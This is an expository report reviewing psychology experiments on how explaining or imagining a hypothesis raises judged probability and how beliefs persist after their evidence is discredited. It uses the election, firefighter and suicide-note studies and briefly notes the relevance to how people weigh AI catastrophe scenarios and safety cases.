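# How explaining a hypothesis raises belief in it, and what this means for arguments about AI catastrophe and AI safety

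## The two effects and how they are measured

People who explain or imagine how a hypothesis could be true tend to judge it more likely afterwards. This is the *explanation effect*, a rise in the hypothesis's *judged probability*, which is the chance a person gives it, whatever its real chance. People also often keep all or part of a belief after learning that the evidence that produced it was worthless, which is called *belief perseverance*. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s.

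An experiment before the 1976 US presidential election gives a simple example of the explanation effect. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter better chances than those who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also had to explain the win, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it, which is why the definition covers both activities. Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), reports the same pattern for explaining and imagining.

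*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested belief perseverance in Stanford undergraduates, who read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful one preferred risky choices in half of the booklets and cautious choices in the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the link between risk-taking and success, and most of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence. Even after learning this, students who had read about a successful risk-taker had a higher opinion of risk-taking than those who had read about an unsuccessful one.

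Both effects bear on arguments about advanced AI, where people often encounter an *AI catastrophe scenario* (a step-by-step account of how such AI could kill or disempower most people) or a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Knowing how much of their persuasiveness comes from going through a detailed explanation, and how much from the reasons in it, would help explain why people believe these arguments, but it would not show whether the arguments are correct.

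### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss this research often fail to distinguish three claims: that a person came to judge a hypothesis more probable, that the person is overconfident, and that the person kept believing it after the evidence for it was discredited. Each could be true without the others.

*Overconfidence* is confidence higher than the rate at which one turns out to be right, so demonstrating it requires knowing which answers were right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier work in which people were wrong about 20% of the time on answers they had called absolutely certain, and were willing to stake money on those answers. The researchers had an answer key, but a forecast of a single election has no comparable key, because one result cannot settle whether 55% or 70% was the better number. Carter did win, so the students who had imagined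 his victory were closer to the outcome than the others.

A rise in judged probability can therefore be an improvement. If an event really has a 30% chance, somebody who moves from 10% to 20% after explaining it shows the explanation effect and becomes more accurate. Many papers call the effect "explanation bias", which implies an error. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, use that name when people who explained or imagined an outcome give higher estimates than people who had no such task. This definition compares the two groups' estimates with each other, not with actual outcomes. Hirt and Markman treat overconfidence as a different bias that similar mental processes may produce.

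Most of the classic experiments show that judgments moved, or that a belief survived, but do not check the judgments against events. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, did check them, using word associations. Thirty Hebrew-speaking students saw 45 pairs of words and estimated, for each pair, what percentage of people given the first word would say the second as the first thing that came to mind. The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average, according to published norms, was 9.4%. Every student guessed too high. But the experiment included no explanation task, so it cannot show that explaining makes such errors worse.

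Perseverance raises a different problem of proof, because a belief can outlast the evidence for it and still be true. The standard method is the *debriefing paradigm*: researchers give people false evidence, tell them it was false, and then measure what they believe. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) used invented scores on an unfamiliar test, and found that people's views of their own ability could survive learning that the scores had been fixed in advance. In the firefighter study, the debriefing also told students that the experimenters did not know the true relationship between risk-taking and success, so the surviving belief could not be shown to be a mistake by comparing it with a known answer.

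Anderson and colleagues gave two reasons. First, when all the evidence for a belief, or for a change in belief, turns out to be fictitious, the belief should return to where it was before. Second, students were randomly assigned one of two booklets, which moved their beliefs in opposite directions, and the real relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students had originally supposed. This shows that the group as a whole went wrong, but not which students ended up further from the truth. Anderson and colleagues also allowed that a particular student might reasonably keep a changed view, for instance because the false cases had brought to mind a real mechanism or genuine evidence that the debriefing did not discredit.

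### Why a control group matters

Both definitions compare what a person believes with what they would have believed otherwise. Researchers could ask people twice, before and after, but people who have written down a number may stick to it to be consistent. Anderson and colleagues considered a similar problem in their own study, because their students had to state the relationship they saw in the two cases before the debriefing. They thought this was unlikely to explain the result, partly because perseverance had also appeared in an earlier study that used the same materials without that step.

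The usual solution is to use the answers of a *control group* as the baseline. Participants in this group answer the same final questions but explain nothing, or see no evidence.

Many experiments instead compare two groups that explain or imagine opposite outcomes. The difference between the groups does not show how much each task changed belief, because there is no baseline. Suppose students who explain a Carter win put his chances at 60%, and students who explain a Ford win put Carter's chances at 45%. If students who explained nothing would have said 45%, the whole 15-point difference comes from the Carter group. If they would have said 60%, it all comes from the Ford group. If they would have said 52%, both groups moved about equally.

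The firefighter data show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a real result. On one measure, students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make risky choices. The researchers subtracted the percentage for unsuccessful firefighters from the percentage for successful ones, so a positive score meant the student believed risk-takers do better.

| Group in the first experiment | Average score | Distance from control group |
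|---|---|---|
| Saw the risk-taker succeed, then debriefed | 36.0 | +10.5 |
| Saw the cautious man succeed, then debriefed | −1.3 | −26.8 |
| Control group, saw no evidence of a link | 25.5 | n/a |

The bottom row shows that people with no evidence already thought risk-takers make better firefighters. Measured from that baseline, the students who saw the cautious man succeed (−1.3) kept the larger shift in belief after the debriefing, and their shift accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between the two debriefed groups. Measured from zero, they would seem to have dropped their belief almost entirely while the other students kept theirs.

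That split deserves some caution because the control group had only ten members, who attended separate sessions, and Anderson and colleagues describe the displacement as roughly symmetrical on a combined score from three measures. Their second experiment, which varied whether students wrote an explanation, had no control group of this kind. It can therefore show that writing an explanation pushed the debriefed groups further apart, but not how far either group moved from its likely starting point.

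A control group's estimates aren't necessarily accurate either, because its members have to answer a question about the event, and the question may itself raise their estimates. Hirt and Markman cite considerable research in which merely naming a future outcome made it seem more likely. The word-association students explained nothing and still guessed about five times too high, so they would have made a badly inflated baseline. An explanation effect is the amount by which explaining raises estimates above the control group's.

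### Percentages, odds and log odds

Percentage points are an awkward measure of how far a belief has moved, because a ten-point gain near 0% represents more evidence than a ten-point gain near 50%. Odds show this difference. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p).

A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Moving from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies the odds by 9/4, or 2.25. Moving from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which multiplies them by only 1.5.

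These multipliers have a direct meaning under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A student who goes from 10% to 20% after writing a paragraph has changed their belief as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would warrant. The student may have remembered something relevant while writing. If not, it is hard to see what evidence the increase reflects.

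The *log odds* of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up. With natural logarithms, 10% is −2.20 and 20% is −1.39, a step of 0.81. The step from 50% to 60% is 0.41, half as large. If one piece of evidence moves somebody from 10% to 20%, a second, independent piece of equal strength adds another 0.81 and moves that person to 36%.

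Only some of the published results can be put on this scale. The firefighter scores, for instance, are differences between two estimated percentages and don't directly measure the probability of a hypothesis. Even when participants did give probabilities, converting a group's average into odds is only approximate, because the log odds of the average probability generally differ from the average of the participants' individual log odds.

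### Known outcomes and other people's explanations

In a *hypothetical explanation task*, participants explain an outcome that they know is hypothetical. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977), for example, had people explain why a psychiatric patient might later have taken his own life or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that nobody had reported either event, but they still judged the one they had explained to be more likely.

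*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to see that outcome as having been more likely than it appeared beforehand. In Fischhoff's experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), people who were told of an outcome judged it more likely in retrospect, whether or not the report was true, and were largely unaware that the report had influenced them. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork call the inflated predictions in their own study "in a sense, a mirror image of the hindsight bias", since in both cases the outcome people have in mind affects how they interpret the situation that led up to it.

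Despite the resemblance, results on hindsight are not evidence for the explanation effect. People who hear that an event occurred may fail to set that knowledge aside when trying to recover their earlier view, whereas a hypothetical task gives them no such knowledge. The firefighter experiment falls between the two, because the students believed the cases were real while explaining them and found out only later that they were not.

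Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science network's atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found a small effect of 0.12, with an interval that excluded zero. The disagreement may therefore be more about how large the effect is in this design than about whether it exists. There is less information about replications of the experiments on explanation and perseverance. FORRT's list for the *Journal of Personality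 and Social Psychology* has no entry for the 1975, 1977 or 1980 studies by Ross, Lepper, Anderson and their colleagues, though replications may exist that have not yet been added to the atlas.

It also matters who does the explaining. In the firefighter study, students wrote their own explanations, whereas people who read a catastrophe scenario or a safety case receive someone else's. Writers draw on what they already know and presumably choose reasons they find plausible. Readers may learn new facts, which could justify a change of mind, but they may also distrust the author or notice a step that does not follow. Tešić and Hahn, in work on explanation and source reliability, summarise earlier research as consistently showing that "providing an explanation" for an event increases confidence in it. That phrase could describe a student writing for an experimenter or an expert addressing the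 public, but an experiment on students does not show how much an expert's audience will change its beliefs.

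## Experiments in which people explain an event that has not happened

According to Hirt and Markman, a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz was the first to demonstrate the explanation effect. People read a detailed clinical history of a psychiatric patient, then wrote an explanation of his supposed suicide or his supposed contribution to the Peace Corps (the US government's overseas volunteer programme). Explaining the event made them judge it more likely.

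Because the event is hypothetical, any change of opinion has to come from what participants did with the history they already had. Suicide is terrible and helping the Peace Corps is admirable, so a bleaker or kinder view of the patient could not by itself have raised the estimates for both.

A long case history gives people many details they can use in an explanation. For example, if an invented patient lives alone and rarely sees his family, one participant could write that loneliness drove him to despair, and another that it made him look for a cause to join. Neither has any reason, while writing, to think of the other's explanation.

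### Elections and football

Early researchers thought that explaining an event made it seem more likely by creating causal connections that led to it. Carroll proposed more simply that people find an event easier to imagine once they have pictured it, and treat that ease as a sign that it is probable. Psychologists call this *availability*, judging probability by how easily examples or reasons come to mind. If Carroll was right, people shouldn't need to write an explanation. That fits his election experiment, in which adding an explanation made no difference to the predictions of the 97 undergraduates.

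This result is weak evidence that explaining adds nothing. If about half of the students wrote explanations, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between explainers and imaginers only if the true difference was at least 0.57 standard deviations. For a difference half that size, the chance was a little over 25%. The imaginers probably did some explaining too. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) describes Carroll's students as imagining circumstances under which Carter or Ford might win, and it is hard to think of such circumstances without thinking of reasons for the win.

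Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, compared the effects of imagining an outcome with those of imagining reasons for it. The difference matters because reasons can justify a change in belief. Remembering a real weakness in Ford's campaign gives a student some grounds for raising their estimate of Carter's chances, but picturing Carter giving a victory speech does not.

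In his second, less well-known experiment, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, identify it as the students' own team, at the University of Pittsburgh. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the prestigious matches that follow the regular season. But their predictions of the team's season record showed no such effect.

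Imagination may have less effect on students' guesses about a team's record because students who follow the team know roughly how many games it plays and how it did last year. A bowl bid also depends on other people's decisions, so it may be easier to talk oneself into. Or the difference could be chance, since a researcher who measures two things in a small sample will sometimes find an effect on only one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Kitzmann and Mistele's summary leaves out the null result, so their readers would think the second experiment simply confirmed the first.

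Sherman, Zehner, Johnson and Hirt (1983) had people explain a hypothetical result of a football game. Koriat and colleagues report that these people thought that result more likely than did people who had explained the opposite result. This comparison, like Carroll's, lacks a baseline. Hirt and Sherman (1985) also found the effect with sporting events, in work on the role of prior knowledge. It isn't obvious whether knowledge should strengthen or weaken the effect. A keen fan has more facts from which to build an explanation, but also has a firmer opinion to change and is more likely to think of reasons why the other team might win.

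### Predictions about one's own life

What a student imagines might affect their own test results, though not who wins an election. Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock (1981) asked people who were about to solve anagrams (words with their letters scrambled) to explain a hypothetical success at the task. People who explained success then thought it more likely. Hirt and Markman list this experiment among those in which explaining affected what people later did as well as what they predicted.

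That makes the higher estimates harder to criticise. Suppose a student would normally expect to solve half of the anagrams, and would be right. After explaining how she might succeed, she expects to solve 60%, tries harder, and solves 60%. The explanation task raised her estimate, which fits the definition of the explanation effect, but the estimate was also correct. Nobody can defend a higher estimate for Carter in this way.

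Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some people to imagine winning a contest and others to imagine being arrested for a crime. Both groups came to believe more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. As with suicide and the Peace Corps, the effect appeared for both a pleasant event and an unpleasant one, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

The same researchers then studied homeowners who could buy cable television, which was still fairly new. Some imagined themselves watching cable and enjoying its benefits, while others received an information packet about it. Those who imagined it were more likely to ask for a free week's trial and, eventually, to subscribe. The comparison group had also learned about cable, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. Subscribing also costs money, which makes it a more serious response than a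 questionnaire answer.

However, imagining pleasant evenings in front of the television may make people want cable more, and they can buy it for that reason without changing any belief about probability. Forecasts of one's own actions generally have this problem, because "I will probably subscribe" is partly a prediction and partly a decision. The cable study is good evidence that imagining can influence people outside a laboratory, but not that it makes them overestimate events they don't control.

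Anderson (1983) found that the more often participants imagined themselves doing something, such as donating blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it. Szpunar and Schacter point out that he told participants not to imagine exactly the same event more than once. Each repetition therefore added a new way the person might end up giving blood, and people who had thought of five ways arguably had more reason to expect to donate than people who had thought of only one.

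### Events that are hard to imagine

Imagining an event can raise or lower its judged probability. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds reported that people thought they were more likely to catch a disease when they could imagine it easily, and less likely when they found it hard to imagine. Most people can imagine having a headache, for instance, more easily than having an inflamed liver.

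Schwarz and colleagues (1991) found something similar with memories. Kitzmann and Mistele describe how the researchers asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. People who recalled twelve rated themselves as *less* assertive than people who recalled six, even though they had more examples. Most people struggle to recall more than about eight, and those asked for twelve seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

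These results limit the claim that explaining a hypothesis raises belief in it. The best-known experiments used outcomes that were easy to explain. In 1976, Carter and Ford were the two main candidates, and anyone who followed the news could have said how either might win. A good season for a championship team is also easy to imagine. If an experimenter asked for twelve reasons why a minor candidate would win, participants might end up less convinced than when they started. The disease experiment suggests that a hard enough task can have this effect, but it doesn't settle how hard the task must be.

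### Imagining the same event again and again

Szpunar and Schacter tested whether repetition has an effect when people imagine exactly the same event each time. Thirty students at Boston University first listed 110 people they knew, 110 places they had been to and 110 everyday objects. The researchers combined these at random into sets of one person, one place and one object. A week later, each student spent 12.5 seconds on each of 90 sets, imagining an event within the next five years that involved all three. A third of the events had to be positive, a third negative and a third neutral.

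The next day, the students imagined half of the events three more times, following their own one-sentence descriptions and trying not to add details. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 events again, this time rating each one on several five-point scales, including one from "very implausible" to "very plausible". In total, they imagined half of the events four times that day and the other half once.

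| Type of event | Plausibility, imagined once that day | Plausibility, imagined four times that day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | +0.34 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | +0.50 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | +0.13 |

The increases were statistically significant for positive and negative events but not for neutral ones. The students at first found these odd combinations of people, places and objects fairly implausible, and after four repetitions they found them only slightly less so. Their average rating was still below the middle of the scale.

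After one round, students rated negative events less plausible than neutral events, which matches what they expected of their own lives. At the end, the researchers asked half of the students to predict their daily experiences over the next five years, and these students expected 18% to be negative and 44% neutral. After four rounds, however, the students rated negative events about as plausible as neutral ones. Repetition had removed a distinction that the students themselves seemed to accept, without giving them any new information about their futures. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because the share of all experiences that are negative is a different quantity from the plausibility of one particular event.

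Ease alone doesn't explain the pattern very well. With repetition, neutral events also became much easier to imagine, rising from 3.04 to 3.77 on the ease scale, while positive and negative events rose from 3.04 to about 4. Neutral events therefore had roughly three quarters of the emotional events' gain in ease, but less than a third of their average gain in plausibility. Neutral events barely changed in how emotionally arousing they were. Across students, larger increases in plausibility for emotional events went with larger increases in arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). With only thirty people, these correlations are too imprecise to rank, and the 95% confidence interval for ease runs from about 0.07 to 0.68. Szpunar and Schacter also warn that such correlations don't establish what caused the increase in plausibility.

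A brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, had a similar result with 22 participants. On average, participants rated the plausibility of events they had imagined often at 2.93, compared with 2.60 for events they had imagined less often.

Neither experiment measured probability. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because they feared that students would rate the likelihood of such unusual events close to zero, leaving little room to detect a difference. As a result, a half-point rise cannot be converted into a change in odds. The students also wrote no explanation beyond a one-sentence summary, so the results are evidence about the effect of imagining an event, but only indirect evidence about the effect of explaining it.

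### How well these results are likely to hold up

Most of these experiments are old and, where the number of participants is known, small. Large replication projects give some idea of how much to discount such findings. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat positive results from 164 papers, using the original materials where they could and submitting their plans to reviewers in advance. They obtained a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of all the papers and 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers.

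Effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted them to a common scale, the correlation coefficient r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In psychology, the median was 0.29 in the original papers and 0.11 in the replications. A study with 97 people, the size of Carroll's first experiment, would have about an 82% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29, but only about a 19% chance of detecting one of 0.11. A researcher would need about 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation.

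The papers in that project date from 2009 to 2018, so it did not directly test research from the 1970s and 1980s. Tyner and colleagues say that replicability might have been higher or lower if they had gone further back. Assuming it was higher would be optimistic, because the original studies in their sample had a median of 206 participants, about twice as many as either of Carroll's experiments. The success rate also ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of thirteen measures of success was used. Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, which makes some decline likely even if every original study was competent and honest.

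Roughly even odds therefore seem fair for any one of the classic experiments. The explanation effect as a whole deserves more confidence, because researchers have reported it in experiments involving psychiatric patients, elections, football, anagrams and crime. These are *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea with different materials. They show that the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to the 1976 election, but they are easier to report selectively than exact repetitions. A researcher whose new version fails can conclude that the materials were wrong and never publish it, whereas a failed exact repetition is harder to dismiss.

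The studies are also less independent than the number of topics suggests. Steven Sherman was an author of four of those described above, and Robert Cialdini of two. Researchers who work together tend to share procedures and any flaws in them. Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't imply that anything is wrong with their work.

A *preregistered* replication, in which researchers commit to their method and analysis before they collect data, would be more informative, but the replication atlas lists none for the 1977 experiment. Without one, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and the published sizes are probably too large.

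### Guessing the aim, and misreading the question

Even with a bigger sample, participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find and go along with it. A student who has just spent several minutes imagining a Carter victory and then has to predict the winner could easily work out the purpose of the exercise. The football result counts slightly against this explanation, because a student who wanted to please Carroll could have predicted a better season record as well as a bowl bid. But such a student might change only the answer that seemed easiest to change.

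Some studies hid their purpose better. Szpunar and Schacter mixed the plausibility question in with four other ratings and a memory test, and found in interviews afterwards that the students hadn't realised what the experiment was about. But the memory test may have drawn their attention to repetition. Just before rating each event, students had to say whether they had imagined it earlier that day, and they were almost always right.

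Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie (1985) separated the imagining from the measurement more completely. They had people imagine being in a car accident, and later a "consumer advocacy group" telephoned them, supposedly for a survey. Compared with a control group that had imagined something irrelevant, these people agreed more with several statements about traffic safety. Probably few of them connected the call with the experiment. But agreement with such statements is an attitude, and people can care more about road safety without thinking accidents are any more common.

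The other studies involve the same trade-off. The results of the cable study, the telephone survey and the repeated-imagining experiment are the hardest to attribute to participants trying to please an experimenter, but these studies measured purchases, attitudes and plausibility. Carroll asked for predictions about an election, which are much closer to the judgments this report is about, but his participants could guess his aim more easily.

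The other problem is that participants asked how likely an event is may answer a different question, such as whether they can see how it would happen. Explaining the event almost guarantees that they can, since they now have at least one account of how it could come about. If participants answer this way, their estimates can rise without any change in how often they expect such events to occur.

The word-association experiment by Koriat and colleagues suggests that such misreadings could be large. Its question was unusually clear because it asked for a percentage of people. Students guessed 8.4% on average for pairs with no association in the published norms. They guessed about 62% for weakly associated pairs, where the true figure was 4.4%, and about 78% for more strongly associated pairs, where it was 23.9%. Even a weak association raised the estimates by more than 50 points, while one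 five times as common raised them by only about 16 more. The students seem to have paid far more attention to whether two words went together than to how many people would produce the second one.

Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the second word changes how people understand the first, which would make this a real error about frequency and not just a misunderstanding of the question. Either interpretation is a reason for caution about experiments that ask vaguer questions than theirs. Tyner and colleagues point out that, in general, two studies can share a faulty measure, so their results can agree and still be misinterpreted. Repeating Carroll's experiment with his original questions and thousands of participants could establish that the answers change, but not whether the participants' expectations change too. Asking people to bet on the outcome would be a better test, because someone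 who can merely picture a Carter victory has no reason to risk more money on it.

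## Experiments in which the evidence for a belief is withdrawn

In the debriefing paradigm, unlike in the hypothetical tasks, participants believe the evidence is real until researchers withdraw it. If an explanation can support a belief by itself, participants who explained the evidence should keep more of the belief than those who didn't.

### False scores on a test with suicide notes

Ross and colleagues published the best-known early experiments of this kind in 1975, two studies with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Each participant read suicide notes and tried to tell the real ones from the fakes. The researchers presented this as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Few people have tried such a task, so participants had little idea how well they should do.

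The researchers then gave each participant a randomly assigned score. *Belief Perseverance*, a Changing Minds web page that summarises the study, lists the scores as 10, 17 or 24 correct out of 25. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports that participants were told they had done worse than the average student, about as well, or better. Some then answered the final questions immediately, while others first learned that their scores were random. These questions were about how well they thought they had done, how well they would do in future and how good they were at this kind of task.

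After an "outcome" debriefing, which revealed only that the scores were random, the women with high scores still thought better of their own performance and ability than the women with low scores did. Because the scores were random, the two groups should have been about equally good at the task, and their answers should have been about the same once they knew the scores meant nothing. A fuller "process" debriefing, which also described perseverance itself, generally removed the false self-perceptions.

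In the second experiment, observers who watched the participants receive their scores and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. The participants may have kept theirs because people like to hold a flattering opinion of themselves, but that wouldn't explain the observers' result, since their own self-esteem wasn't at stake.

Another possible explanation is that participants distrust the debriefing. Greenspan and Loftus mention an old worry that participants who have just learned of one deception may suspect a second. A woman who was told she scored 24 might wonder whether the experimenter was now lying about the score, and it would then be sensible for her not to dismiss the score completely.

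Distrust can't explain every result of this kind, though. Anderson and colleagues mention experiments on persuasiveness and logical reasoning that discredited people's first impressions in more natural ways. In one experiment of this type, high-school students watched either an excellent or a useless instructional film, and so succeeded or failed at the task it taught. Some of them later saw the other film, so they could see the difference in teaching for themselves and didn't have to take an experimenter's word for it. They recognised how good or bad their own instruction had been, but their mistaken views of themselves persisted.

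### The firefighter experiments

The 1980 firefighter study extended the method from beliefs about one person's score on an unfamiliar test to a general belief, which students formed from only two cases.

In the first experiment, the main measure was the judged gap in risky choices between good and bad firefighters. On this measure, the two groups of debriefed students differed by an average of 37.3 points. Students who still believed the same cases were real had averages of 51.8 and −14.2, a difference of 66.0 points. About 57% of the difference therefore remained after the debriefing. About 71% remained on the two other measures, in which students predicted the success of four new trainees and the answers of good and bad firefighters to five new dilemmas.

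Anderson and colleagues describe the students' theories as having "survived virtually intact", because the decline after debriefing wasn't statistically significant (F = 1.59). This description is too strong, since only 57% of the difference remained after debriefing, and with only ten students in each group that wasn't debriefed, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

The students seem to have understood the debriefing. In interviews afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none said they had doubted it. They thought the relationship they had explained was the true one and the invented cases had little to do with it. One student, who had read about a successful risk-taker, warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because nobody could believe the opposite relationship.

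Everyone who read the cases in that experiment also wrote an explanation, so it couldn't show whether writing one mattered. In the second experiment, sixty Stanford students each read one of the same two booklets. A third of them wrote an explanation and then learned that the cases were fictitious, a third learned this without writing anything, and a third did neither. The two booklets and three conditions made six groups of ten students.

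| Procedure | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious man succeed | Difference | Share of original difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 | 100% |
| Written explanation, then debriefing | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 | 67% |
| Debriefing only | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 | 48% |

The last column divides each difference by 111.4, the difference among students who still believed the cases. About 67% of that difference remained when students had written an explanation, and about 48% when they hadn't, so asking students to explain added 19 percentage points.

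All of that added fifth came from students who saw the cautious man succeed. Those who had written an explanation averaged −35.3, and those who had not averaged −14.0. Students who saw the risk-taker succeed gave almost the same answers whether or not they had written one.

### How much weight the extra fifth can bear

On this measure alone, the written explanation had no statistically significant effect. The F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the random variation between students, was 1.71. If explanation had no effect, a value at least that large would occur about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction in perseverance of about 10% of the original difference to an increase of about 47%, treating the original difference as exact.

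When Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures, the effect of explaining was larger and statistically significant, with an F of 7.86, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Its size can be calculated from their published F values, because the square root of F is proportional to the difference between two groups when the groups are the same size and every comparison uses the same estimate of random variation. F was 125.76 for the students who had no debriefing, 69.74 for those who explained and then had one, and 19.24 for those who had only the debriefing. The square roots are 11.2, 8.4 and 4.4, so about 74% of the combined difference remained after the debriefing among students who had explained, and 39% among those who had not.

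| Measure | Survived with a written explanation | Survived without one |
|---|---|---|
| Judged gap in risky choices | 67% | 48% |
| Answers to five new dilemmas | 84% | 45% |
| Predictions for four new trainees | 73% | 15% |
| Combined | 74% | 39% |

A written explanation therefore contributes about a fifth on one measure and about a third on the combined measure. For the new trainees, students who had written nothing kept so little of the difference that it was no longer statistically significant.

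The second experiment also had no group of students who wrote an explanation and were not debriefed, so all the percentages are relative to the original belief of students who wrote nothing. Writing might have strengthened the belief before the debriefing, as in the hypothetical tasks, without making it harder to dislodge. For example, if explaining had raised the original difference from 111 to 140, the surviving difference of 74 would be 53% of it, not much more than the 48% that survived without an explanation. The explainers would still have ended up with the stronger belief, but the 67% figure would overstate how much of their original belief survived.

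The first experiment did include students who explained and were not debriefed, and they differed by only 66.0 points. Explainers in the second experiment who had been told that the cases were invented differed by more, 74.3 points. The two experiments used the same materials at the same university, so a gap of this size between them is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as precise.

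The students who wrote nothing had probably thought of explanations too. The instructions told everyone to look for a relationship between risk-taking and success, and the booklets gave each firefighter's reasons for his choice. A student who reads that a successful firefighter took a risk, and why, already has most of an explanation. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of being asked to write an explanation, and some of the 48% that survived without a written one could be due to explanations the students formed without being asked.

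### Why an explanation might outlast its evidence

Anderson and colleagues think that perseverance comes partly from the explanations people construct. People build an explanation to fit the evidence they have, but once built, the explanation no longer depends on that evidence. Their example is a scientist who finds fossils in some region and works out why early humans might have lived there. If the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence, the reasons for living there still seem good, and the scientist may go on thinking that early humans probably lived there.

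The students' explanations worked in much the same way. Those who had read that the risk-taker succeeded often described a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Those who had read that the cautious man succeeded described a firefighter who weighed the dangers before acting, and a reckless one who endangered himself and others. Neither story mentions the two men in the booklet, so learning that those men were invented doesn't contradict either story.

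Some students didn't write such a story and only restated the cases, noting that the successful man had chosen more of the risky options. If general reasons sustain a belief, these students should have given it up more readily, and in the first experiment they did. In the second, where only twenty students wrote explanations, the correlation was in the same direction but not significant. Such a correlation could also appear even if writing the reasons had no effect, because a student who already thought that firefighters need to take risks would find general reasons easy to write down and would keep the belief after the debriefing.

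Later work fits the account. In *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, Anderson and New propose that people's beliefs may depend on which causal arguments come to mind most easily. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) add that people produce causal explanations spontaneously. They also cite work in which people with more arguments available showed more perseverance.

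In *Abstract and Concrete Data in the Perseverance of Social Theories*, a 1983 paper separate from his work on imagining blood donation, Anderson found that students' beliefs still persisted a week later. They persisted more strongly when students had read about two individual cases than when they had seen a statistical summary, although two cases are much weaker evidence. One possible reason is that people find it easier to build a story around a person than around a percentage. But vivid cases are also easier to remember, so the result doesn't separate the effect of explanation from that of memory.

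A better test is to stop people from explaining. Fleming and Arrowood tried this with a distracting task in *Information Processing and the Perseverance of Discredited Self-Perceptions* (1979), and found no perseverance when participants had no opportunity to explain their results. This supports the causal account more directly than a correlation would. But a distracted person may also pay less attention to a score or forget it sooner, and would then have less of a belief to preserve.

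### People who knew in advance

In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff reported a result that is harder to reconcile with the causal account. They told 92 students that their feedback on a task was false, half of them before the task began. Someone who already knows that a score is meaningless has no reason to wonder why she got it, so she should have no explanation for it later. The false scores still affected the students' estimates of how well they had done.

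As the title suggests, the researchers thought that people see through a denial to the claim behind it. To understand "you did not really get 24 right", a student has to think of herself getting 24 right, and that thought may influence her even if she fully accepts the denial. On this account, a belief can persevere without the person having explained why it might be true.

But the students' ratings of their ability did not show the same effects as their estimates of performance. An estimate of performance is a number on the same scale as the false score, so a student who has no idea how many notes she judged correctly may start from the false score and adjust it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. She can do this without thinking that she has any special talent. A belief about her ability involves some view of why she did well or badly, so an explanation should affect it more.

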